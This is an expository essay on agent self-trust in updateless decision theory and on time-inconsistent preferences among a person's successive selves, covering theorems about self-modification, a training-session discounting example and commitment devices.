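Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use a weaker notion of trust, in which an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it doesn't prefer to modify its other self when it has the chance. The agent compares expected utilities, so it doesn't need to prove that all its later conclusions are true. Its memory counts as part of what it observes, and a self-modifying action fixes in advance how it will respond to some other observation.

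Their results, which they describe as mathematical sketches, concern two versions of updateless decision theory. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a complete policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification is worth as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

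The authors don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and the later self does no new thinking. They want a result that respects the *Vingean principle* that a theory of trust must allow for cases where the agent can't predict what its later self will do.

UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice. Its memory is erased after the first press, but it still knows which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self has less than a one-in-three chance of pressing green, red has the higher expected payoff. An agent like this could gain by modifying its other self.

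A theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The most informative one shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't trigger further modifications.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing the later self to take an action is worth as much as learning that it would take that action anyway.
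- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. The agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its later self will choose the later half of that pair, without knowing which action that is.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but it needn't know which actions this will produce.

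The proof compares forcing a later action with leaving the later self alone. By fairness, forcing the action is worth the same as learning that the later self would take it anyway, which can't be worth more than the best pair of actions. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well if its later self picks its half of that pair. Action coordination implies that the later self will do so if it follows UDT 1.0, and the agent already knows that it does, so forcing the action gains nothing.

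Faith in joint argmax demands much more than knowing which rule the later self runs, since a program can write that rule itself. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for some error in this estimate. An error of ε can make self-modification look better by at most ε. The agent can trust itself fully in the long run only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible self-modifications together as the agent learns.

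### When the later self chooses again

In these theorems, the agent has the same utility function at every moment, but a person's later selves often want something different. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* deals with such conflicts. It explains that an agent is *dynamically consistent* if her future selves endorse her plans and carry them out.

Suppose a training session has a value of −6 on the day and 8 the day after, and each day's self counts everything after that day at half its value. On Monday, a session on Tuesday is worth (−6 + 8)/2 = 1, so Monday's self plans to train. On Tuesday, the session is worth −6 + 8/2 = −2, so Tuesday's self stays at home.

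If this person were a program, Monday's self could enact "the plan register will hold 'train' on Tuesday" but not "I will train on Tuesday", because Tuesday's code evaluates the session again without reading the register.

Economists have treated a person's successive selves as players in a game since Strotz's work in 1955. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes the usual solution as a policy from which no present self would gain by deviating if later selves follow it. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) calls it untenable to insist on a plan that a future self would find suboptimal. In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou recommend that agents who can't bind themselves correctly anticipate what they will do later and act accordingly. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives conditions under which such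 a policy exists in finite problems, even if each self reassesses its uncertainty.

Monday's self should therefore expect Tuesday's self not to train, and shouldn't pay for a session in advance. But it could choose a different state, in which Tuesday's self owes a fine of 3 for staying at home. Tuesday's self then loses 2 by training and 3 by staying at home, so it trains. Gold (2013) points out in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* that, in standard decision theory, a present self can achieve self-control only by changing the options or incentives of later selves.

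If there are many sessions, the person may not need a fine. Each future session is worth 1 to today's self. If today's self expects training today to lead to ten more sessions and skipping to lead to none, training is worth −2 + 10 = 8, so it trains. If it expects later selves to skip whatever it does, training is worth −2, so it skips. Either expectation is accurate if all the selves share it.

*On Defecting On Yourself* describes the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory of addiction in similar terms. A drinker's only stable patterns are to quit for good or to give in every time. A drinker who has a history of giving in may predict that she won't resist, and so not try to commit herself. Her choice today can affect what she expects of herself tomorrow only by adding one more day to the record on which she bases that expectation.

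The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a later self could have a reason to keep an earlier self's resolution. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* says this is so when resolute choice leads to the best outcome for the person's selves. This fits the repeated sessions, where each self gains 8 if they all train. It doesn't give Tuesday's self a reason to keep the resolution in the single session, where that self loses 2.

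The model in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) is closer to a program that chooses its later states. Each self acts on its worldview and chooses the next self's worldview. It judges the future partly by its own worldview and partly by those of later selves. An equilibrium is stationary if what each self does depends only on its current worldview.

A self can always pass on its own worldview unchanged. The next self would then do what the present self was about to do, and everything after that would happen one period late. In equilibrium this delay can't be an improvement, so the future the self chooses must be worth at least as much to it as its present experience. But no later action is better than its present one when judged by its own worldview. The later selves must therefore be at least as satisfied on average, by their own standards, as the present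 self is.

So a later state can be a decision target even though the later self will choose again, but the present self has to value the state by everything that would follow from it, including those further choices. The description "Tuesday's self owes 3 for staying at home" is enough to predict what Tuesday's self will do, but "the plan register holds 'train'" is not. Such predictions are easy when the later self only compares two numbers, and much harder when the agent leaves a decision to its later self because that self will know more or will have had longer to think.
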